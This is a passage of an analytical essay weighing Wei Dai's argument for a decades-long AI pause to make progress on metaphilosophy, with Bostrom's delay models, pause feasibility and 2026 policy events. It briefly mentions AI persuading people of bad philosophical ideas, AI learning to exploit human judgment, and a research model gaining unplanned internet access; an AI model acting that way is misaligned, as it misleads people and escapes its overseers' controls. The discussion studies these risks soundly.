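The example also doesn't measure how fast philosophers solve problems, because Dai chose the numbers to show that such a curve is possible. If halving each problem's chance of failure took a century of work instead of a decade, a thirty-year pause would raise the chance of solving all four problems from 6% to only 12%. The curve bends upward only if the starting point is pessimistic. With four problems, each extra year helps more than the last only while each problem has more than a 25% chance of remaining unsolved.

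It also matters whether the four problems are independent. If one insight would solve them all, they would succeed or fail together, and the middle column of the table would apply to the whole set. This is a little awkward for Dai, who values metaphilosophy partly because it could help with so many other questions. The more a solution to metaphilosophy would also solve other problems, the less his example supports a long pause over a short one, though finding that solution may itself require solving several hard problems.

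To compare the two arguments, we can apply Dai's point to MacAskill's kind of uncertainty. Suppose there are four independent problems, each of which might need anywhere from one to 1,024 years of work, and each doubling of the time spent is equally likely to contain the solution. Going from one year to two raises the chance of solving all four by only 0.01 percentage points, while going from 16 years to 32 raises it by nearly four points. MacAskill's rule that every doubling is worth the same still holds if each solution is valuable by itself, but it fails if one unsolved problem is enough to spoil the future.

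The toy model that MacAskill and Moorhouse used in *Better Futures* multiplies several factors together, so one very low score makes the whole product low. If MacAskill takes that model seriously, he has some reason to value long pauses more than his logarithmic curve suggests. He could reply that people will make partial progress on every factor within months, but the shape of the curve can't establish that claim about philosophy and politics.

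### Human intelligence enhancement and better decisions

Another of Dai's reasons is technology that enhances human intelligence. He expects it to become available during a long pause, and each new generation to speed up the work as it matures. Suppose the first children with enhanced intelligence are born five years into a pause and begin original research at twenty-five. A twenty-year pause would end while they were still at school, but a forty-year pause would give them ten years of research. If they tripled the pace of research, the fourth decade would produce as much progress as the first three combined.

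Raising human intelligence could make a very long pause much more valuable, but only if more intelligent people are also better philosophers. They would probably find flaws in arguments faster and remember more of the literature, but they might also defend their favourite intuitions more ingeniously. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, graduate training in philosophy didn't protect people from the effects of order and wording. This evidence is indirect because training isn't intelligence, but it is a reason not to assume that greater intelligence removes such faults.

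On the other hand, if Chalmers' worry is correct and humans aren't intelligent enough to answer the big questions, a long pause may be worth having only if it includes human enhancement. People would then have to decide which abilities to enhance, and perhaps whether to give children a stronger sense of duty or a weaker attachment to their own group. Those choices could shape the answers the next generation reaches, so they would raise some of the same worries about value corruption as AI does.

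Dai also suggests that society may reach a threshold of good judgment. Suppose that after fifteen years of debate, governments understand the risks well enough to make a near-optimal decision about AI, such as keeping the pause until the risks are acceptable. The fifteenth year would then be worth far more than any other, and a pause that ended after fourteen would miss most of the benefit.

Nobody knows where such a threshold is, though, so the expected benefit of a pause rises gradually with its length rather than all at once. If the threshold is equally likely to come in any of the next hundred years, each extra year of pause adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching it. The second decade is then worth the same as the first. Besides, a society that can agree to halt AI for several decades may already have reached the threshold.

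### Pausing now, later or more than once

The best length for a pause also depends on when it begins. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Dai was surprised that MacAskill, who expects the future to fall far short of its potential even if humanity survives, wants to wait until AI reaches human level before pausing. Dai prefers what the campaigner Holly Elmore calls "Pause NOW". He argued that many opportunities to improve the future come early in the transition to advanced AI, and that people will lose them for good unless they pause soon.

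Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that a pause would plausibly be ten times as beneficial if it came when AI could already help significantly with the work Dai had in mind. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He thinks the capacity to pause is limited, so people should use it when they will gain the most, and that pausing shortly after the release of GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He called all of this very tentative, and said he would still prefer a world on the verge of an international pause to the actual one.

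If Davidson's figure is right, a one-year pause at human-level AI is worth ten years of pausing now. Even if there is only a 30% chance that AI speeds up philosophy tenfold, and a 70% chance that it leaves the pace unchanged, a later year is worth 3.7 ordinary years on average (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1), so waiting still looks better. Pausing early is better only if the later pause is much less likely to happen, or if AI does enough harm in the bad case to undo almost three years of ordinary progress every year.

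Dai thinks AI could set philosophy back while mathematics and technology advance quickly. If AI is better at inventing plausible arguments than at finding correct ones, it could persuade people of its bad ideas or convince them that their own bad ideas are good. People could avoid this by ignoring the AI's philosophical advice, but only if they realised it was bad.

Davidson is more optimistic. He expects AI to speed up philosophy less than mathematics and coding but more than science and technology, which depend on experiments. He also believes AI has been pretty good at philosophy and strategy so far, though he accepts that it won't speed them up at all if it can't do them properly. There is still little evidence on whether it can. Tests of whether AI can tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones would therefore help people decide when to pause and whether to trust AI afterwards.

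A later pause might also be harder to get. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues this, defining human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. It allows, though, that job losses could create enough political support to outweigh the economic pressure to continue. The two pauses may start close together anyway, since governments would need time to agree on a pause and write the rules.

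Dai questioned the assumption that there can be only one pause. An early pause could create the institutions and the precedent for another. It could also give people time to make AI more trustworthy and better at philosophy, so that the second pause achieved more. Davidson agreed that pausing today might make a future pause more likely, but worried that it could have the opposite effect if people saw nothing concretely useful come of it.

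This is a good reason to give an early pause modest goals that people can check. For example, researchers could measure how often current models change their moral verdicts when someone rewords the question, then try to reduce that rate. This work would give voters some evidence to consider when deciding whether to pause again, though it wouldn't solve metaphilosophy.

Dai's condition for ending a first pause is that AIs be aligned and competent at philosophy and strategy. Davidson doubted that developers could meet it with the capabilities AI had at the time. If he is right, the condition might be impossible to meet during a pause, because the pause would forbid the more capable models needed to end it. Davidson asked whether a slowdown with the same total delay would be better, since developers could deal with alignment problems as they arose and build more philosophically competent AI.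 A slowdown would avoid this problem, but it would also let AI become more persuasive while researchers were still improving its philosophical competence.

### What would fill the time

Time doesn't produce philosophy by itself. A twenty-year pause in which five people worked on metaphilosophy would yield a hundred years of work. If 1% of the 7,685 philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited to their survey switched to the subject, they would do more than that in sixteen months. A short pause with many researchers could therefore do more than a long one that almost everybody ignored. (What those researchers should study, and whether anyone would pay them, is a separate problem.)

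Extra researchers can't fully replace extra years, because people need time to learn the subject and to find the flaws in one another's ideas. MacAskill estimates that a university student typically takes about three years to start making meaningful contributions to AI safety. He also notes that the newer fields he recommends have few organisations or fellowships to take people in. Someone who first heard about metaphilosophy at the start of a six-month pause would probably still be reading the introductory papers when it ended. This supports Dai's claim that the first stretch of a pause may be less productive than the next, but it equally supports training people before any pause begins.

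Philosophers' overall support for most views hardly changed in the eleven years between Bourget and Chalmers' two surveys. If a decade-long pause changed opinions that little, it would hardly affect what governments did. But the philosophers surveyed weren't trying to reach a joint answer by a deadline, and a field can progress while its members stay divided, for instance when someone discovers that a popular argument fails. The surveys are therefore a better guide to what would happen if philosophers worked as usual during a pause than to what a serious effort could achieve.

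Dai lists several uses for a pause besides solving metaphilosophy. People could look for ways to make AI better at philosophy, or study how anyone comes to know moral truths. They could persuade companies to consider AIs that are unsure what is good but want to do it, and look for ways to make such AIs safer for humans. They could also tell more people about the problem, so that more would be working on it when development resumed. Several of these would be useful even if the big questions remained open.

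During a pause, philosophers could still use existing AI models to look for objections and gaps in their reasoning. *Balancing safety and waste* asks whether humanity would be better equipped to create superintelligence after another hundred or thousand years, and suggests judging this by whether humanity's decisions would rest on more reflection and evidence. It adds that authoritarian regimes or terrorists might use the time to catch up.

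Some of the benefits of a pause may be available without one. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists slowing the intelligence explosion alongside other measures, such as using AI to improve human decisions. In his exchange with Dai, MacAskill proposed doing the tedious work of training AI on philosophical problems early, so that it could start making progress months sooner, and making sure leaders listened to the results. Making AI useful for philosophy six months earlier would bring much the same benefit as a six-month delay at the end.

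Dai replied that this could backfire badly if AI learned to exploit human judgment instead of making real progress. He also asked what would happen if leaders couldn't, or shouldn't, trust the results. MacAskill's plan saves months only if the AI's philosophy is good, whereas a pause gives people time to find out whether it is, provided someone uses that time to build tests of it.

### Problems that have been open for centuries

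One commenter objected that even a few decades may not reduce some of these risks to an acceptable level, particularly if they involve problems that people have been trying to solve for centuries. The commenter's example was the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests instead of their own. Consciousness is an even better example, since philosophers have argued for centuries about how the mind relates to the body.

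If all we know about a problem is how long it has been open, we can roughly estimate the chance of solving it during a pause by dividing the length of the pause by the time the problem will have been open when the pause ends. For a problem that has been open for 300 years, a 30-year pause gives a chance of 30 ÷ 330, or about 9%. If a good future depended on solving four such problems, and they were independent, the chance of solving them all during the pause would be less than one in ten thousand. So the need to solve several problems favours a long pause only if each is reasonably likely to be solved during it.

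The estimate looks better if we count work instead of years. If the next thirty years brought as much work on a problem as the previous three centuries, the same rule would give a 50% chance of solving it in that time. Metaphilosophy may be a good candidate for such an increase, since Dai thinks almost nobody is working on it in the way he wants. But philosophers have argued about their own methods since antiquity, and it's hard to say how much of that work to count.

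Another commenter thought it better to ask whether people understand enough to take a particular step safely, and found talk of solving a field misleading. Someone without a full theory of consciousness might still show that a popular test for it is worthless, and a parliament could then stop using that test to decide which digital minds to protect. A pause of ten or twenty years seems much more likely to produce such results than a complete solution.

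This makes the fifth premise easier to believe, but it makes it harder to say how long the pause should be. The same commenter favours a ban on human-level AI for at least a very long time, and finds it plausible that it will never be safe to build AI more capable than humanity, unless that AI is a continuation of humans, such as an uploaded mind. If so, no amount of philosophical progress would be enough to end the pause. Otherwise, people would still have to agree on which steps they understood well enough to take, and they might disagree about that as much as they do about consciousness.

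## What delay costs and whether a slowdown can be achieved

The sixth premise is that better answers to philosophical questions would be worth what we give up to get them. The losses from delay could be very large. During a pause, people would die whom advanced AI might have saved, and humanity would face other catastrophes without its help. Humanity would also start using the resources of space later, and a badly designed pause could do damage of its own. How much these losses matter depends on whose interests count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published one calculation that supports enormous patience and another that supports moving fast.

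### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the stars. The supercluster that contains the Milky Way has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost every second. If digital minds lived there instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

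Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should put safety ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes only about a billionth of what they offer. An existential catastrophe, which wipes humanity out or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, could waste nearly all of it. Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

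Locking a civilisation into a terrible moral theory could count as an existential catastrophe under this definition even if everybody survives. By this arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of such a mistake by one in a hundred million.

But the arithmetic includes only the resources wasted by waiting. Suppose nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of permanently ending civilisation, and successful AI would remove them. Each year of delay then loses about 0.1% of the future's expected value, a million times the loss from wasted resources. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these background dangers against the danger of launching AI. Waiting remains worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows each year by a larger percentage than the annual background danger. With a 0.1%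 background danger, a 90% chance would have to rise to about 90.1% within a year. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

Even someone who cares mainly about the distant future therefore has some reason to hurry. That reason is weaker if advanced AI would add to the other dangers instead of removing them, as one critic of Bostrom's later work expects.

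### Counting only the people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligent AI would be best, considering only people who already exist. He prefers to compare building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers have, because 170,000 people already die every day.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so they live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI could add only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

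Bostrom denies that this makes a 97% risk acceptable, and the choice between now and never isn't very realistic. He then supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people keep dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. Long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety research makes moderate or slow progress. When progress is fast, a short delay is enough, and when there is almost no progress, there is usually little point in waiting.

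Other assumptions change the eight-month figure moderately. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before makes the best delay 2.6 years. If life after AI is also twice as good as life now, it's best to launch at once. If people also care less about each extra year the more years they already have, the best delay is 1.1 years. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay.

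In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. It is often best to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, a policy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This policy may suit work on containing and testing AI. Moral philosophy would speed up in a similar way only if the finished system were good at philosophy, and it might not be.

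### How much safety a year of delay must buy

At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the 8.3 billion alive. Suppose AI launched today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise save everyone from an ordinary death. On average, 90% of people would survive. After a year's delay only 99.25% of them would still be alive, so the risk would have to fall to about 9.3% for the same number to survive. The year has to cut the risk by roughly as much as the share of people who die during it. (The cut can be slightly smaller, because AI would have killed some of those people anyway.)

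| Length of delay | Share of today's people who die before launch | Risk at launch that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% |
| 1 year | 0.75% | 9.3% |
| 5 years | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| 10 years | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| 14 years | 10% | 0% |

If the risk from AI is 10% today, a delay of more than fourteen years can't improve the survival odds of people now alive, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. If the risk is 20%, the limit is about thirty years. Both limits are slightly too long because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. A pause of several decades, which Dai thinks is probably necessary, is therefore hard to justify by the survival of living people unless AI is very dangerous.

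However, Bostrom's timing model makes waiting look more harmful than it is. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Most people die old, so this rate greatly overstates the number of deaths in the next few years.

The death rate strongly affects how long a delay is best. Let *p* be the current risk from AI and *d* the share of people who die each year. Waiting helps as long as the risk falls by more than *d*(1 − *p*) − 1/1,400 a year, where the last term represents the extra year of ordinary life that people get by waiting. In Bostrom's example, the risk starts at 20% and at first falls by about 2.1 percentage points a year. With his death rate, the threshold is 1.9 points, so waiting is barely worthwhile. With a death rate of 0.75%, the threshold is about 0.5 points, and the best delay rises from eight months to about eleven years, or perhaps ten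 if we allow for ageing.

How long to wait also depends on whether AI would save everyone. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that only billionaires might get the long lives. If AI would save just a third of the people who would otherwise die, each year of delay would do about a third as much harm as if it saved everyone. Another commenter pointed out that AI could make life worse than death for many people, for example by giving a few people permanent power over everyone else. If so, it would be worth waiting longer to avoid a bad launch.

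Medical progress might continue during a pause. People could keep using existing AI to look for drugs, and might find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait fifty years with fewer deaths than now occur in ten. One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom also doubts that AI short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates much, since new treatments have to go through long clinical trials. Still, anyone who wants a pause of several decades has a strong reason to fund research on ageing.

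### Why philosophical mistakes hardly count

Bostrom sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including digital minds with moral status, infinite ethics and unusual decision theories. He thinks they matter but are harder to analyse. Much of Dai's worry is about these same considerations.

Some philosophical mistakes would harm people who are alive now, since anyone who lived for another 1,400 years would live in the society those mistakes produced. The benefits of a one-year delay would roughly equal its harms if it made life after AI about 0.75% better, even if it did nothing for safety. Preventing value corruption might improve life by that much. But a mistake about how many people to create, or what to do with distant galaxies, would make little difference to most people alive today.

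Suppose a ten-year pause leaves the risk of extinction from AI unchanged but raises the expected value of a surviving future from 10% of the best feasible one to 11%. If only people alive now count, the pause is a bad idea, because about 7% of them die during it and the rest gain almost nothing. If everyone who might ever live counts equally, it is an excellent idea, because the surviving future becomes a tenth more valuable, while a background risk of 0.1% a year lowers that value by only about 1% over the ten years. Two people who agree on all these facts could still disagree about the pause, because they disagree about whether it is a loss when happy people never exist.

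That is a question in population ethics, one of the subjects in which Dai thinks people can't yet trust their answers. Anyone who dismisses unsolved philosophy because of the deaths during a pause is relying on an answer to one of philosophy's hardest questions, and so is anyone who dismisses those deaths because the future is so large. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people who care mainly about those who exist would have to balance the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age, and should put more emphasis on speed.

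In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the view in this 2026 paper as a possible faction in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly of competing moral theories. He doesn't claim that the view is correct. Another commenter tried a simple compromise in which living people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example with a 20% risk, this lengthened the delay from eight months to eleven years, even at Bostrom's high death rate. People could then expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120. When they gave up half of their life expectancy, the delay was at least 28 years in every case.

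This compromise is appealing because a modest sacrifice by the living allows a much longer delay. But the model gives no reason to set the sacrifice at a tenth rather than a hundredth or a half, and moral theories have no common scale that would settle the question.

One could leave the choice to the people whose lives are at stake. Commenter Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom asks that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people would think you were mad if you offered them a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse.

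A vote would be fairer than letting a company decide, but it wouldn't make the answer right. Future people and digital minds can't take part, and the voters would be using the same philosophical judgment that Dai distrusts. Haggstrom is also wary of calculations that favor reducing existential risk. He was once extremely uneasy that politicians might take literally Bostrom's claim that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

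### How a pause could go wrong

Nobody can simply choose a launch date, although the calculations so far assume that somebody can. Bostrom also lists fourteen ways that a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm.

The most familiar objection to a slowdown is that rivals would carry on. If careful developers stop, the work may move to careless companies, uncooperative states or secret laboratories. If the rules exempt national security, it may move into the military, where outsiders can see less of it. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that these all describe a failed pause, and added that governments already control nuclear material and that large data centres are currently no harder to control.

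The comparison with nuclear material is encouraging, but governments can't know in advance whether a pause will succeed. Suppose a successful pause would raise the chance of a good future by five percentage points and a failed one would lower it by two. An attempt would then be worthwhile only if it had more than about a 29% chance of success. Supporters of a pause need to argue both that a successful pause would be good and that success is likely enough to justify trying.

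Another danger is that hardware and algorithms could keep improving while training is paused. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, the same computers could do about a thousand times as much after ten years. When the pause ended, AI might advance so far within months that people would have no chance to get used to the stages in between. The same commenter answers that a real pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. Inspectors could probably monitor chip factories, but it's much harder to stop people from thinking of better algorithms. A slow restart might work better, for example with a yearly limit on the computing power that any developer can use.

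A pause might also come too early. Davidson has warned that if nothing useful happens during it, people may refuse to pause again when it matters more. The commenter thought this might have been true in 2023 but is unlikely in 2026. That's plausible for safety research, which now has much more capable systems to study. Whether it holds for philosophy depends on how much AI can help, and Dai and Davidson disagree about that.

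Some people fear that a pause would never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge will rarely be very old or very sick, so at every deadline they may decide that waiting a bit longer suits them. Supporters of a pause reply that it would end once there was a global consensus to end it. But philosophers have failed to reach consensus on their big questions for centuries, so a pause that lasted until they did might well be permanent. Anyone who wants a pause for philosophy's sake should choose an exit condition that people can meet, such as an AI that passes agreed tests of its moral reasoning, or a fixed date after which the pause continues only if governments vote for it.

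Enforcing a pause has its own risks. If chips and algorithms kept improving, dangerous AI might eventually run on an ordinary computer, and a government that wanted to prevent this would have to monitor a great many people. It could also use those powers to impose its own moral views on everyone, which is the kind of lock-in that the pause was meant to prevent. Controls on nuclear material haven't led to a world dictatorship, but they restrict something few people want to own, whereas many people own computers.

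The easiest pauses to arrange are also the shortest. A company ahead of its competitors can stop without a treaty or inspectors, but only until one of them catches up. Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months and isn't sure who has it. The United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest AI centres are idle. A pause of several decades would need an agreement binding nearly every country, so it would be the hardest to achieve and the most likely to become permanent or oppressive.

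This is a serious problem for Dai, because if a pause must last decades, the pauses that companies and governments can realistically arrange are much too short. He has suggested that short pauses might set a precedent for longer ones. But if decades are necessary and nobody can arrange them, people who share his worry should probably put more effort into research that can continue while AI advances.

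### Pauses, bills and a lawsuit in 2026

AI companies have begun to pause, but only briefly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A company can evidently stop its own work when it wants to, but it is unclear whether it could do so for ten years while its rivals continued.

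Congress is also considering slower development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, and as of 4 December it was not law.

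On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

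The White House is an obstacle to any long halt. President Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Trump could change his mind, and his tone had already softened since September, when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. But even if he supported a pause of several decades, several of his successors would have to maintain it.

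The reported reasons for these pauses and proposals concern containment, liability and threats to human survival. Dai, writing on an internet forum, gives a different reason, which is that people don't yet know how to answer philosophical questions, but no company or legislator seems to have taken it up.

The reason for a pause affects when it ends. A company that stops because a model got onto the internet can start again once it has cut the connection, even if nobody has learned anything about consciousness. Philosophers could still use the time from a pause made for other reasons. If regulators used the SAFE AI Act to halve the pace of AI progress, advances that would have taken ten years would take twenty. Dai's supporters might therefore get more time for philosophy by backing limits that others want for safety than by asking for a pause of their own.

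## Whether metaphilosophy research is tractable and neglected

People who want better answers to philosophical questions could pay researchers to study philosophical reasoning now, while AI development continues. This would need no treaty and would cost very little compared with halting an industry. Whether the money would be well spent depends mostly on how tractable and how neglected the problem is. Neglect is ambiguous evidence here, because people may avoid metaphilosophy for the good reason that they don't know how to make progress on it.

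### What the researchers would do

Some of the research Dai has in mind is modest, such as finding what philosophical problems have in common or an explicit method for solving some of them. The most ambitious version would explain how people or AIs should solve problems in general. Dai accepts that a fully general method may not exist. But people make slow progress on a wide variety of confusing questions, and he thinks we can at least try to understand how they do it.

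Thane Ruthenis attempted such an explanation in an essay that won a prize from AI Impacts, a research group. Ruthenis thinks the core of philosophical reasoning is finding a good way to divide up a subject. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. To fit their measurements, they had to give it positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals, which gain weight when they burn. Dividing matter into atoms and molecules works for every chemical reaction, so chemists could stop debating what their subject was about and study it.

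Ruthenis makes this more precise with a condition from probability theory. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the details of some system, and let H be a short summary of it. H is a good summary if anyone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one detail from all the others:

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other details) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

For example, you can learn a lot about one part of a spinning gear by examining another, but this adds very little if you already know the gear's material and speed. On this account, philosophers look for H, while most other thinking uses an H that somebody has already found.

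Ruthenis's account fits the history of chemistry well, but it's less clear how it would help with ethics. Chemists gave up phlogiston because it conflicted with their measurements. But two theories of population ethics can each fit most of our intuitions and differ only about which ones to reject. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and one of the competition's judges, comments in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) that Ruthenis has described one characteristic activity of philosophers, and that theoretical physicists do it too.

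A more practical project would be to test whether judges can tell good arguments from persuasive ones. Researchers could collect a hundred sound arguments and a hundred with a flaw that experts agree on, such as a word that changes meaning halfway through, and write a plain and a polished version of each. Suppose a judge gives the plain sound arguments an average of 6 out of 10 and the plain flawed ones 4, and polish adds 3 points to either kind. The polished flawed arguments would then average 7, higher than the plain sound ones. A judge that scores this way, whether a voter, a professor or an AI, shouldn't be grading philosophy. But the test would cover only known flaws, and a company could use the judges' scores to train a more persuasive AI.

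Historians could contribute case studies of past progress. One of Dai's readers suggested looking for cases where someone turned an unfalsifiable question into a technical problem, and asking who did it and why. Asked for examples of philosophical competence, Dai found really good ones hard to think of, but he suggested the game theory of nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on government policy. The historians would also have to study failures. If the founders of probability theory and the founders of phrenology both made vague questions more precise, then precision can't explain why only probability theory succeeded.

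Researchers could also test new methods on old debates. They could give people arguments from a debate those people haven't studied, hide the later replies, and see whether a proposed method helps them predict which arguments later faced serious objections. This would be harder with AI models, since their training data probably includes the replies. To test AI models, researchers could update the 2025 critique test and check whether rewording a question changes a model's moral verdict.

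### How much of a solution would help

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai estimates that a full solution will take several decades, based on the slow progress of comparable fields. The history of logic suggests that this is, if anything, optimistic. Mathematicians had been proving theorems for more than two thousand years when Gottlob Frege published the first modern system of formal logic in 1879. Another fifty years passed before Kurt Gödel proved that the rules of its basic part are complete, meaning that they can derive everything that follows from a given set of axioms. No one has yet done for metaphilosophy what Frege did for logic, so a full solution may be more than fifty years away.

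But a research programme could be useful long before that. If researchers found that people's verdicts on imaginary populations barely change when a million people become a billion, philosophers could give less weight to intuitions about enormous populations, including the horror that most people feel at Parfit's conclusion. That wouldn't settle population ethics, but it would make accepting his conclusion more attractive. Dai has said that ultimate foundations would be nice but that he will take whatever he can get.

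Dai, who worked on cryptography, also wants AI researchers to treat their own theories of ethics the way cryptographers treat amateurs' new ciphers, which nobody should rely on until experts have reviewed them extensively. Cryptographers can't prove that most of the ciphers they use are secure, but they reasonably trust the ones that have survived years of attack. A philosophical method might earn trust in the same way, without a complete theory behind it. This would be harder in philosophy, because refuting an argument usually doesn't end the dispute with its defenders, whereas someone who breaks a cipher can prove it by reading the message.

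### Who works on it

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai described four unnamed people he knew in AI safety to explain why almost nobody had joined him. One expected the first human-level AI to gain a big lead and, if aligned, to quickly produce uploaded human minds, which could answer the philosophical questions. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent and was pretty sure it would work, but was too busy to publish or discuss it. A third kept metaphilosophy in mind but worked mostly on other things. The fourth thought the problem was important and too neglected, but felt better suited to getting AI to do what its users intend.

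Each of these is a sensible reason for one person to work on something else, but together they leave the problem with only a forecast about uploading, an idea that nobody else can check, and some work done in spare time.

LessWrong, the forum where Dai publishes most of his work, has a *Meta-Philosophy* page that gives a rough measure of how little people have written on the subject. It lists about 120 posts dated between 2010 and 2026. More than half have a score of one point or less, and many of those are private theories of consciousness or the universe. Fewer than forty have at least 20 points, and Dai wrote eleven of them.

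Academic philosophers write about their own methods, and have had a journal called *Metaphilosophy* since 1970. But few work on what AI developers would need. Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that perhaps fifty philosophers engage with effective altruism or AI safety at all, and some have moved on to other work. He thought they had no credible signs that anyone wanted philosophical research, and that developers probably wouldn't use it unless the philosophers also worked hard to persuade them. Dai published a list of problems for philosophers in 2019, and six years later he knew of no concrete follow-up.

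Academic incentives may be part of the trouble. A former philosophy graduate student told Dai that job candidates do better if they defend their ideas dogmatically. He also passed on a professor's cynical advice not to mention an interesting flaw in your own theory, because a reviewer who discovers it will want the paper published so that they can write their own paper pointing it out. A new programme could pay people to find flaws in their own work, and this wouldn't need any breakthrough.

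More has happened since 2023. Dai had considered funding a prize himself but was reluctant, partly because he didn't want to look as if he had to pay people to take an idea seriously. In April 2024, AI Impacts' *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* offered $25,000 in prizes. Dai was going to be a judge but withdrew because of timing problems. The competition drew 90 entries, and the top four won between $3,000 and $7,000 each. Ruthenis came second. The other three top prizes went to Rudolf Laine for essays on how wisdom relies on stored experience, Chris Leong for comparing ways to train wise AI, and Gabriel Recchia for an essay on whether people should simply build more datasets.

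Two of the judges' comments are useful warnings for anyone funding more of this work. Linh Chi Nguyen had reservations about highly conceptual work on philosophy and wisdom because it takes so long to have any practical effect. Bradford Saad, a philosopher, thought Ruthenis theorised about philosophy without showing deep familiarity with it, and preferred more caution. A programme staffed only by AI researchers would risk repeating old mistakes, but academic philosophers working alone might repeat the habits that Dai wants to study.

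Forethought has also taken up the subject. Its interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy?* (2026), covers whether a good future needs philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions. Another episode discusses whether people could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy, which Forethought considers difficult because they would be judging work beyond their own ability. That is a metaphilosophical question in Dai's sense. Much of Forethought's work, such as comparing policies for space or digital minds, is philosophy or strategy rather than metaphilosophy.

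Steinbauer (2026) reports growing demand from technology companies for expertise in ethics, reasoning and AI safety in *August/September 2026*, a news column in *Philosophy Now*. Steinbauer also notes that philosophy graduates in the United States had an unemployment rate of 5.1% in 2024, compared with 7% for computer science graduates. Those figures cover graduates in every kind of job, so they are weak evidence about hiring by AI companies.

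Any such hiring would be a change from what Dai saw in 2025, when he compared AI companies to a firm building a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists. The only philosopher he knew of at one was Amanda Askell at Anthropic, though another philosopher told him that Anthropic had at least a few working on alignment. But a philosopher who helps a company decide when a chatbot should give medical advice is doing applied ethics. That work is worthwhile and may improve the chatbot's advice, but it doesn't teach anyone how to tell whether an ethical theory is right.

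Metaphilosophy is therefore less neglected than it was in 2023, mostly because people now talk about it. Probably no more than a handful of people work on it full time in the sense Dai intends. The prize fund of the 2024 competition would pay a researcher on $200,000 a year for about six and a half weeks.

### Whether the subject is too broad or too abstract

The critic who doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy thought that such a broad concept was probably a sign of confusion. Another reader went further and argued that if metaphilosophy covers every problem, nobody can solve it, because of well-known limits such as the fact that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem).

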